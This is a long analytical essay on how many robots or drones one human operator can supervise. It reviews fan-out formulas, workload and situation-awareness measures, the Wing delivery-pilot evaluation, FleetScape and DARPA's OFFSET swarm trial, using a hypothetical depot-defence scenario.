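The most quoted number in civil aviation is four aircraft per person. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology studied people who monitor self-flying aircraft from the ground. According to Aerospace America, a consultant who attended their presentation understood them to say that more than four "would be problematic". She called this the first practical indication of what the ratio should be.

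The researchers themselves were more cautious, writing that going from 4 to 10 vehicles "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new display. Their evidence included comments from operators who had looked at still mock-ups of a ten-vehicle screen. In the real flights, five drones were in the air at once, but each supervisor watched only one. In later simulations with several aircraft per person, the operators said they would have to rely more on automation for routine work so they would be free for emergencies. None of these findings is a measured drop in performance at the fifth aircraft. Co-author Michael Politowicz told the magazine that there was no single answer because so much depends on what the operator has to do.

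### Why the numbers differ

These studies don't give a common limit, partly because they measure success differently. Olsen and Wood counted robots in motion, whether or not each one was searching anywhere useful. The rescue studies measured the whole team's results, so an operator could reach the best total while using every robot badly. The missile researchers looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. The evidence from NASA included the operators' own opinions.

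The tasks also differ in how long a vehicle can go without its operator's attention. A missile on its way to a target may need nothing for minutes, while a simple maze robot needed a new order every few seconds. Porat and colleagues found a similar gap for drone operators between monitoring the health of aircraft and managing their missions. According to the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, a recent study involving Coventry University arrived at five self-driving cars per remote supervisor. This doesn't contradict the figure of 12 for missiles, because the tasks are different.

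A review that Chen and colleagues quote puts the plateau for ground robots that look for targets at "somewhere between 4 and 9+ robots", depending on the robots' autonomy and the surroundings. This fairly summarises the laboratory work on that task. Applying it to the defence of a depot assumes that the formula still works there, which four of its premises make doubtful.

### What an attack does to the premises

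The formula applies only when the robots are independent of each other, so that the operator can finish with one and leave it alone. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the operator has to make the other push too to keep the box straight, and then the first needs attention again. The operator's work grows in proportion to the number of robots if they are independent, but faster if they depend on each other like this. Sycara and Lewis expect such control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots. The sergeant would have this problem when moving a robot from the eastern fence to the north, because another robot would have to close the gap. Robots that coordinate among themselves are not independent either, but they can reduce the operator's work, since one order may be enough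 for a whole group.

Similarity matters less, because the budget of attention can be added up for a mixed team. If a flying robot needs 20 seconds in every 80, or 25% of the sergeant's attention, and a wheeled one needs 30 seconds in every 300, or 10%, then two flying and five wheeled robots take up exactly 100%. Four flying and three wheeled ones take up 130%. Both teams have seven robots, so a ratio of one operator to seven robots would be right only for the first. The budget still leaves out the effort of switching between different machines.

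The assumption of steady demand is a more serious problem. The five robots in the example need help at intervals of 30 seconds. If all five need it at once, the last one waits 120 seconds and the average wait is 60 seconds, even though the amount of work is the same. The formula also leaves out the order in which the operator helps the robots. In one experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, robots reported their own breakdowns, and operators did worse when the screen showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed them all. In a second experiment, where breakdowns took different lengths of time to repair, doing the quickest repair first gave better results on several measures than following order of arrival. That rule makes sense for stuck robots, but in an attack the quickest problem to deal with may not be the most dangerous.

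*Dynamic Operator Overload* replaces the averages with a running estimate. Its model measures time pressure from moment to moment and uses the operator's eye movements to track where attention goes, so that it can predict in real time when a person is about to fail. The researchers tested it on simulated drones that suffered damage if they crossed danger areas, and it also worked on variations of the task. A model of this kind could warn the sergeant's unit of a coming overload, but it wouldn't determine beforehand how many people the unit should bring.

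In the formula, performance is also either acceptable or not, so with a fan-out of five, the fifth robot is fine and the sixth is one too many. Sycara and Lewis point out that real operators adjust. They may spend longer on a robot when things are quiet and neglect it for longer when they are busy. The results per robot then decline smoothly as the team grows, without a sudden drop at the fan-out. Someone still has to decide how much decline to accept, because the formula doesn't determine that.

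The hardest assumption to keep is that nobody is working against the operator. The participants in these experiments faced mazes, disaster scenes and simulated threats, with no live opponent trying to overload them. At the depot, an enemy could make every term in the formula worse. Attacking the robots shortens their neglect time. Decoys lengthen the interaction time, because the sergeant needs longer to judge what is there. Jamming can lengthen the waiting time by stopping a robot from reporting trouble. If the neglect time falls to 30 seconds while the interaction time and the waiting time both rise to 45, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 90 + 1, or about 1.3. An attack from several sides at once can also require several decisions at the same time, which an average rate of demand doesn't reflect.

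### "Only an upper limit"

Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out formula sets an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, for given people, machines and tasks. They say explicitly that it isn't meant to predict the exact number. Most of the broken premises lower the real number, so they don't make the limit false. If careful measurements give a fan-out of three for a certain search, a manufacturer who promises ten under the same conditions has to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the robots need less help or take orders as a group.

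An upper limit can still be too loose to be very useful. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common models and found that both overestimated what people achieved. They explain that neglect time conflates how long the robot can manage alone with how long the operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and according to the paper, the less accurate the operator's belief is, the further the actual fan-out falls below that limit.

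The sergeant's robots can manage alone for 120 seconds, which allows a fan-out of five under the simple formula. A sergeant who doesn't trust them and checks on each after 60 seconds can supervise only 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3 robots. One who trusts them for 240 seconds may take on more robots, but each then spends two minutes of every round performing below the acceptable level.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random in the maze and timing how long it ran before it got stuck or reached its goal. The result was consistently too high. Real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave the robot only short trips because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring activity time.

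*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports that the newer model predicted the measured fan-out better than the older ones in three successive experiments. This is encouraging, although the evidence comes mainly from the model's developers. The result also suggests that more autonomous robots won't help much until their operators have learned when to leave them alone. Soldiers could learn that in training, but an attack may change how long the robots can manage, and the sergeant would have to notice the change as it happened.

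If the depot's fan-out is five on a quiet day, one person could handle at most five vehicles during an attack that only made things harder. But that limit would be nearly useless for deciding how many people to send. The unit would need to know the neglect time, interaction time and waiting time under attack, and none of these experiments measured them in those conditions.

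## Workload and understanding of the situation

The fan-out formula counts the seconds an operator spends on each vehicle, but not how demanding those seconds are or whether the operator understands what is going on. Researchers call the first workload and the second situation awareness, and treat them as separate.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited capacity. Hart and Staveland define it as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance, according to *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021). Two sergeants could therefore defend the depot equally well while one works much harder. Overload is demand above a stated threshold. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. This shortens Mica Endsley's definition, which Hussein and Abbass quote in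 full in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018).

Awareness usually falls as workload rises. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment in which 13 people landed a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The more control loops they had to handle themselves, the higher their workload and the less attention they paid to fuel, altitude and terrain. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports that people who assist self-driving vehicles remotely also rated their awareness slightly lower when they had more to think about.

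Workload and understanding of the situation don't always rise and fall together. *Situation Awareness as a Predictor of Performance*, a study of air traffic controllers, notes that most researchers regard them as distinct. An airline pilot quoted in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* said that in old cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". A sergeant at the depot could be shouting into two radios and falling behind, yet know exactly which side is in danger. Another could be calmly watching the north while faster drones come in unseen from the east. A measure of workload would flag the first sergeant and miss the second, who is the one unaware of the threat.

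### Three levels of awareness on two axes

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In an invented example, small drones are 4 km north of the depot, flying at 20 metres per second, and faster ones are 9 km to the east, flying at 60 metres per second.

Perception means noticing both the northern and eastern groups of drones. Comprehension means working out what they are doing. If the northern drones circle without coming closer, they may be a feint to draw robots away from the eastern fence. Projection means predicting which group will matter first. The northern drones could arrive in 200 seconds and the eastern ones in 150, so the eastern group is more urgent even though it is farther away. A sergeant who notices both groups but misjudges what they are doing or when they will arrive could still send the robots to the wrong fence.

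Some researchers think people don't go through the three levels in order. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival model in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find then changes their expectations. A sergeant who has decided that the attack from the east is the feint may stop looking east and miss the drones that would have shown that the decision was wrong. The levels are still useful for deciding what to ask an operator.

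### Measuring workload

The most widely used measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* describes two ways to score it. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings. The weighted score gives more weight to the items the person thinks contributed most to the workload, usually chosen by comparing the six items in pairs.

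The choice between raw and weighted scores can make a big difference. Suppose that after the attack the sergeant gives 90 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 95 for time pressure, 40 for performance (where a higher number is worse), 80 for effort and 60 for frustration. The raw score is 62.5. In the 15 pairs, the sergeant picks mental demand five times, time pressure four times, effort three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never. The weighted score is about 81, because the low rating for physical demand no longer pulls it down.

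Scores from other studies help interpret these numbers. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compared 19 articles that used a set of simulated cockpit tasks. The average score was 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones. The ranges overlapped, from 10 to 56 for easy versions and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either.

The questionnaire also comes too late to warn anyone, and one rating for a whole watch can hide two minutes of very high workload. *Cognitive Analyses for Interface Design Using Dual N-Back Tasks for Mental Workload* adds that the scores vary with the respondent's personality and biases and don't distinguish well between tasks.

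Physiological measures can estimate workload without asking the operator questions. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) fitted drone pilots with a chest strap for heart rate and breathing, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and muscle sensors on both forearms. Software turned the signals into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload and less than 20 as underload. Such estimates can follow workload from second to second, but they don't show whether the pilot has understood the screen. The threshold of 60 applies only to this software and isn't equivalent to a score of 60 on the NASA questionnaire or to being busy 60% of the time.

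### Measuring what the operator knows

The best-supported way to measure awareness is to interrupt a simulation with questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers blank the screen at a moment the operator can't predict and ask what was on it. The sergeant might have to say where the drones were coming from, which group was probably a feint and which would reach the fence first. The researchers then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

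Moens and colleagues examined 14 reviews, which together covered more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Most tools had little supporting evidence. The freeze technique had the most evidence that it measures what it is meant to. Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice, although it is awkward to use.

Pausing to question operators can't work in a real attack, because the fighting won't stop and, as Hussein and Abbass point out, nobody knows the right answers in advance. Even in an exercise, someone has to know what will happen in order to write the questions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on the staff's screens twice a day. Such questions also reflect the researcher's idea of what an operator ought to know, an objection that *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous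 Vehicles* raises about research on drivers. For example, a sergeant who has overlooked the west can get full marks if none of the questions cover it.

Researchers can also ask the questions while the task continues, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains. This suits live work better, but answering takes attention, and a question about the east may prompt the sergeant to look there.

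Letting operators rate their own awareness is easier, but an operator who has missed the drones coming from the east doesn't know it and may give a high rating. Scores on the usual questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, also fall when people report more demand on their attention, so part of any link it shows between awareness and workload comes from how the score is calculated. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones. Cues they could feel raised their scores on this questionnaire without raising their workload. This is encouraging for control designers, but it doesn't prove that the participants knew more about the hazards.

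### One missing drone in seven seconds

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how changes in a swarm's size affect its operators. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Afterwards the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

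In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared clips that showed the same number of drones but came after swarms of different sizes. For example, they compared a 16-drone clip shown after an 8-drone clip with one shown after another 16-drone clip.

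Changing the number of drones by two or four had no clear effect on accuracy, but it did affect how hard the work felt. Compared with no change, people reported the same or lower workload after a small increase, and the same or higher workload after a small decrease, as if some of the earlier effort had stayed with them. The researchers call this a "workload residue". The effect was clear with changes of two drones and less clear with changes of four.

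Small changes in the number of drones affected how hard the task felt but not how well people did it. Sudden increases of eight or more drones lowered accuracy and decreases of that size raised it, while the differences in workload faded. The researchers suspect that a large change makes people start afresh. A commander who relied on the sergeant's own sense of effort would get little warning of the drop in accuracy.

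These effects were modest, and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance. The participants' comments only partly matched the effects. Several felt relieved when the swarm shrank and disoriented when it suddenly grew, but few said that gradual increases were easier.

If the pattern holds for real operators, the sergeant should add reserve robots a few at a time and shouldn't expect much relief when two drop out. But the viewers only monitored the swarm and didn't have to make decisions about the drones or deal with an enemy.

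### Delivery pilots with 76 drones in the air

Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University had pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing do something close to their normal job in Wing's simulator. The drones delivered packages by themselves, and the pilots watched the airspace and the weather. Their main decision was whether to pause the system, which would stop further take-offs.

Each trial lasted an hour. Three ten-minute periods of routine work alternated with three periods in which one crewed aircraft came close, two came close, or the weather turned bad. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers dropped one because of wrong settings. Three of the remaining six began with ten launch sites and three with 24. All six then did a second trial with 24 sites and many more drones.

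| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from the sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in the pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

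With more than twice as many drones, the estimated workload hardly changed, and it never came near the overload threshold of 60. The computer model had predicted overload in every trial. In its standard form, the model adds the same amount of work for each extra drone. Adams and colleagues replaced this with a gentler formula, because someone scanning a screen doesn't study each drone separately:

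workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as its input increases, so going from 29 drones to 76 raises the result by only about 18%. The model's predictions were still about three times as high as the sensor estimates, which the researchers attribute to the model's limitations. A planner who relied on the model would have hired more pilots than the sensor estimates justified.

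Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That claim is too strong, because there were only six pilots and they all did the trial with the most drones last, when they knew what to expect. Their own ratings and answers suggest that practice helped. But the results support the narrower conclusion that the number of drones may matter little to the person watching them if the drones can handle nearly everything themselves.

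The weather task is the best example here of operators making a mistake while calm. The update changed a few characters in a line of coded text. In the first trials, for instance, the wind went from 12 knots to 22. The pilots should then have paused the system, but in their first trial four of the six had not done so after more than two minutes, and three still had not after more than five. Their average workload during this task was about 28, well within the normal range.

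The overall score of 92.6% hides this lapse. In the first trials, the pilots got seven of the 12 questions about pausing the system wrong during the weather task, but only one of the other 96. The researchers say the briefings before the trials influenced the weather results, and the first two pilots didn't know when to expect the update. Nobody would tell the sergeant at the depot when to expect the attack either.

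The task with two crewed aircraft, which comes closest to an attack on two axes, didn't raise the average workload above that of routine work. In the trials with fewer drones, the two aircraft were close together, so the pilots could check both at once. In the trials with more drones, the two aircraft were far apart, and the eye tracker recorded 18% more fixations than in the task with one aircraft. The researchers think the distance between the aircraft is a more likely cause than the number of drones. This fits the idea that two separate axes take more attention than two threats in the same place. But the aircraft stayed on the screen for minutes and weren't meant to require a pause, so the pilots faced much less pressure than the sergeant would.

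### A model of the city in the operator's headset

A display that puts everything in one place might reduce the effort of looking in two directions. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built one for inspecting buildings with drones. The operator wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the city, with the drones, their routes and the finished surfaces in their proper places. The operator can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand and then return to the whole fleet.

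Six experienced pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers stopped each session three times to ask about all three levels of awareness. In the table, a perfect awareness score is 1, and workload runs from 1 to 10.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
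| Perception of the mission's progress | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Comprehension of the mission's progress | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Workload in the pilots' own ratings | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots perceived more of the situation and could better say which buildings had drones working on them. But they understood it less well, and were worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces. They also lost track of which drones were in trouble, with most of this decline coming as the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones. A commander who looked only at output would still have chosen 15 drones, the fleet its operator understood least, because it covered about 480 inspection points across the city, compared with 200 for five drones.

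The pilots said the miniature was their main source of information, and one said it gave him more confidence to fly without looking at the camera picture. These comments are a reason to try such a display at the depot, but they don't show that it improves awareness. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the miniature with an ordinary screen, so the pilots might have scored just as well on one. The study also left out military missions and emergencies.

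Going from 5 drones to 10 hurt awareness in the FleetScape study, while going from about 30 to 76 didn't in the Wing evaluation, probably because the FleetScape drones needed more help. They sometimes lost their satellite position, and the chance of this rose with the size of the fleet. Pilots also had to relaunch drones and sometimes steer them around buildings. In the Wing trials, extra drones created almost no extra problems for the pilot. An attack on the depot would probably be more like FleetScape, since each robot that an enemy jams or damages can become another problem for the sergeant.

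### The trouble with a quiet watch

Hussein and Abbass report that people perform worse when their workload is very low, as well as when it is very high. With little to do, they become less alert and stop actively supervising, which researchers call being "out of the loop". They are then much less able to step in when the automation fails. More automation can therefore reduce the sergeant's workload for most of the night but leave the sergeant less ready for the attack.

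Part of the problem is that the operator's picture of the situation gets old. Suppose an alert sergeant checks every fence once a minute, and a bored one every ten minutes. When the alarm sounds, the alert sergeant's picture is on average 30 seconds old, and the bored sergeant's is on average five minutes old. In five minutes, the fast drones from the east could fly 18 km. The bored sergeant has to find out what has changed before deciding anything, which leaves less time to decide.

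The Wing pilots' estimated workload fell below 20, the threshold for underload, at the start of the trials and briefly later on. Many of them missed the weather update, but inexperience is at least as likely a cause as underload, because most of the misses came in their first trial, when average workload during the weather task was in the normal range. Adams and colleagues didn't test how quickly a pilot could go from a quiet hour to handling an emergency that needed several decisions at once. The evidence that underload could be a problem at the depot comes mainly from research into other kinds of automation.

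One remedy may be to vary the work. Hunt and colleagues cite research in which drone operators did better when their workload changed over time than when it stayed constant. During a quiet watch, the unit could run short drills in which simulated drones approach from two sides and the sergeant has to say which side to deal with first. The software would have to label the drills clearly and end them as soon as a real drone appeared, or the sergeant might still be responding to simulated drones when a real attack began.

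## Commanding vehicles as groups, and the trial with 100 robots

The sergeant needs the same few seconds to give an order such as "watch the eastern fence" whether four robots or twelve will carry it out. If the whole job consisted of such orders, the number of robots would hardly affect how many people the depot needs. In an American trial of this idea in November 2021, one person at a time directed dozens of real robots and sometimes more than 100 simulated ones in a mock town.

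### Three ways the work can grow

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain the idea with a measure called command complexity. It describes how the number of decisions and actions a task demands from the operator grows as more robots join in. Researchers borrow the notation from computer science, where n is the number of robots:

- O(1) means that the operator's effort stays constant, however many robots there are.
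- O(n) means that the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, because the operator instructs each one separately.
- O(>n) means that the effort grows faster than the number of robots, because the operator also has to coordinate them, as with the two robots pushing a box.

Suppose one order to a group takes the sergeant 30 seconds, an order to a single robot takes 10 seconds, and keeping any two robots out of each other's way takes 2 seconds (all three durations are invented).

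| Robots | One order for the group | One order per robot | One order per robot, and every pair kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 12 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 minutes 12 seconds |
| 48 | 30 seconds | 8 minutes | 45 minutes 36 seconds |

The last column grows so quickly because the number of pairs rises from 66 with 12 robots to 1,128 with 48. The column shows a worst case, since robots at opposite ends of a depot rarely collide. With four robots, the three methods take similar times, so we can learn little from a four-robot demonstration about how the operator would cope with 48.

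The notation describes only how effort grows, so a task with constant effort can still be hard. If the group order took ten minutes to compose, the sergeant could give 48 separate orders in less time.

### How "survey this building" becomes one order

The system used in the 2021 trial let the operator point at a building on a three-dimensional map and choose "surveil" from a menu. A program called the dispatcher then picked suitable vehicles nearby, such as drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone planned its own route, and another could take over if its battery ran low. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) adds that the operator could choose the vehicles for a task instead of leaving that to the dispatcher.

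Each robot still takes work to control, but software does that work. Taranta and colleagues, who built a rival system for the same research programme, divide it into layers. The operator chooses a tactic, such as scanning an area from above. The tactic divides the area into regions and sends a robot to each with a simpler command, "move to". That command relies on algorithms that work out where the robot is, plan a path and avoid obstacles. If any layer fails, someone has to do its work by hand.

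Taranta and colleagues compare this way of giving orders to a sports team's playbook, where a leader picks a play the whole team knows. They also cite an interface based on strategy games such as StarCraft, where a player can send one unit, a group or an entire army with the same command. Giving one order to many robots reduces the operator's time per robot. The sergeant's 30 seconds, spread over 12 robots, comes to 2.5 seconds each. In the fan-out formula, the group then counts as closer to one vehicle than to 12.

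Independent robots tend to do worse the longer they go without an operator's attention, but Sycara (2016) reports that a swarm may do better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect she and her colleagues call "neglect benevolence". An operator who keeps correcting a swarm may therefore work harder and get worse results.

### What brings the individual robots back

Faults are the most obvious reason why an operator can't always deal with a group as a whole. An order covers all the robots at once, but they get stuck or break down one by one. The operator's time then has two parts:

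time per hour = (orders per hour × time per order) + (robots × faults per robot per hour × time per fault)

Suppose the sergeant gives ten group orders an hour, each taking 30 seconds, and each robot has a fault every two hours that takes the sergeant a minute to handle. The orders take five minutes an hour for any number of robots. The faults take two minutes an hour with four robots, 24 minutes with 48, and the full hour with 120. With 48 robots, halving the number of faults would save the sergeant 12 minutes an hour, while halving the time per order would save two and a half. For a large swarm, more reliable robots can therefore matter more than a faster way of giving orders.

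According to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, heatmaps and other displays that summarize the swarm can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual robots to find out what has gone wrong.

Mixed equipment can have a similar effect. In the 2021 trial, some robots carried an electronic payload for disabling explosive devices, and others had one for securing an enemy fighter. Some targets needed several robots with the right combination of payloads at the same time. If the dispatcher could find the right robots, the operator still had to give only one order, but otherwise had to search the swarm and assemble the team by hand.

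The sergeant can also undo the benefit by splitting groups. If the 12 robots at the eastern fence become three groups of four, they need three orders. If the sergeant keeps splitting them until each robot is its own group, the work is back to O(n). An attack from several sides encourages splitting, because robots on different sides need to do different things.

### Tasks where the number of robots may not matter

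*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites a finding that the number of instructions people gave didn't change significantly with the size of the swarm. It also cites a study in which more drones made the work feel harder. Both can be true, since people may give the same number of instructions while having more to watch.

Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, found such an effect even in a swarm of 15 robots. They varied how many of the robots were active. With more active robots, people became more aroused and found the task harder, but they were also more absorbed in it and felt that time passed faster.

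How much the number of robots matters also depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a large online study of people controlling swarms of very simple robots, found some tasks in which performance didn't level off as the swarm grew. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), people directing robots that carried an object together needed fewer commands when they could give orders about the object as well as the robots. But giving orders about the surroundings instead of the robots may work less well when many robots have to spread out among obstacles, according to the paper. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) cites research in which operators' mental load rose with the number of robots and with the complexity of the environment.

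The design in *Fluidic Body* (2026) goes further by eliminating orders to robots. The operator's hand pushes a virtual fluid, which moves the swarm. The hand does the same work for any number of robots, so the operator's effort should grow less with the size of the swarm. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They used 16 robots in the technical evaluation and didn't vary the number within any evaluation.

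These results suggest that the number of robots matters least when the operator can state the aim without mentioning any robot, as in "Keep the whole eastern fence in view", and doesn't need to check on robots individually.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

The 2021 trial was part of OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA paid two teams to develop swarms for fighting in cities. Each team brought its own robots and software to a series of field exercises at army training sites. The last took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site with buildings, roads and power lines. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people who commanded one team's swarm. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answers the question in its title with an emphatic yes in the first sentence. Julie Adams also led the evaluation of Wing's delivery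 pilots, and the two studies used similar sensors.

The robots were small and fairly cheap. The wheeled ones cost about $3,600 each, and the several kinds of quadcopter cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, stood in a second-floor room and couldn't see the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a model of the town with the robots, their tasks and any threats they had found. The commander could walk around in the model, enlarge it, and give orders with two handheld devices.

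Most missions had three phases, in which the swarm searched the town for information, looked for an important target, and then tried to secure it. The team prepared a plan for each mission and could test it in simulation beforehand. The commander loaded the plan and started its phases one after another, adding new orders when something unexpected turned up. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

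Only two people took turns as commander. Both had been developing the system since 2017 and normally used the display for three to eight hours a week. A newly trained sergeant might do much worse than these two experts.

Adams and colleagues recorded usable workload data in 12 shifts. Four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles, because it was raining. The other eight were at the training site, where the team planned to use 27 to 140 physical vehicles per shift, usually with simulated ones as well. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, on the same scale and with the same overload threshold of 60 as in the Wing evaluation.

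### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours of recording. (The paper's figure is 3.2%, apparently the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones instead of to the total.) None fell below 25, the threshold for too little work.

The table lists the vehicles planned for each shift. The commanders did not send out all of them.

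| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Physical vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 80 | 5 of 574 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 26 | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0 of 401 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0 of 234 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 35 of 1,076 | 3.3% |
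| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 25 of 1,123 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 86 or 93 (the paper gives both) | Up to 118 | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118, later 81 | Up to 125 | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 of 757 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 25 of 1,094 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | Both, but only 1 measured | 140 | 50 | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

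The shift on 16 November had the most overload estimates, but the shift with the highest share of them was one in the hotel with only 26 simulated vehicles. The other commander then took over with the same number of vehicles and had no overload. On 14 November, the first commander had about 90 physical vehicles, and only one estimate in 185 was overload.

So the number of vehicles is a poor guide to which shifts overloaded the commander. It may still have had an effect, because the missions, the weather and the commander's experience also changed from shift to shift, and nobody varied the size of the swarm while keeping the rest the same.

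### What the commanders were doing when overloaded

On 16 November, DARPA's guests watched the first 35 minutes. The team wanted to launch every vehicle at once and keep as many moving as possible. The second commander started the plan at 10:00 with eight group orders. Dozens of vehicles set off from the same small launch area, and many soon blocked each other.

Normally, the commander would have waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves, but with guests watching, the commander stepped in early with new orders to clear them and launch more vehicles. Workload rose to the overload range within the first five minutes. It peaked at 70 at 10:07, while the commander was trying to tell which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action. Between 10:19 and 10:20, the commander issued 14 orders. Just before the guests left,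 the commander tried to assign almost 60 vehicles in a single order.

During those 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. Workload generally rose before the commander issued new orders, and much of the effort seems to have gone into composing them. Starting part of the prepared plan took little work, but the first commander said it caused a lot of anxiety because one wrong signal could have serious consequences.

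The longest unbroken overload that day came after the guests had left, and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, out of action or in need of new batteries. The difficulty was in understanding the swarm's condition rather than giving it orders, and this kind of work returns to the operator when robots fail one by one.

An even longer overload, of 4 minutes and 15 seconds, occurred the next day, when hardly any robots were working. The radio network kept failing in strong winds, and the team had to restart the system repeatedly. The commander had sent up two drones as a test and was then trying to command 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept malfunctioning. Half an hour later, with the simulation running properly, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the workload stayed mostly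 in the normal range.

In a single shift, one person had a harder time supervising 30 vehicles on a failing system than more than 100 on a working one. This is the trial's best evidence that the number of robots need not determine the workload. But the comparison favours the larger swarm, because its simulated vehicles never blocked each other and always carried out their orders.

The commanders' comments point to the same causes. Both said picking vehicles by hand made the work harder. One said that when they couldn't rely on the dispatcher to choose, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for higher-level tasks. In one shift, the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to keep real drones apart from simulated ones, so the first commander had to select only simulated ones while people stood near the real ones, and a mistake could have injured someone. Placing a ground robot within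 about two feet of a target was also slow because the positions on the map weren't exact.

Delays in the data were another problem. At one point, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and the first commander described giving orders then as "flying blind". In half a minute, the fast drones approaching the depot would fly 1.8 km.

### The largest shift had two commanders

On the afternoon of 18 November, DARPA wanted to deploy its largest swarm yet. Both teams in the programme used the town at the same time, each in its own half. Adams's team put 140 physical vehicles in the launch area and later added 50 simulated ones. Its two commanders ran this swarm together, so we can't tell from this shift how many vehicles one person can handle.

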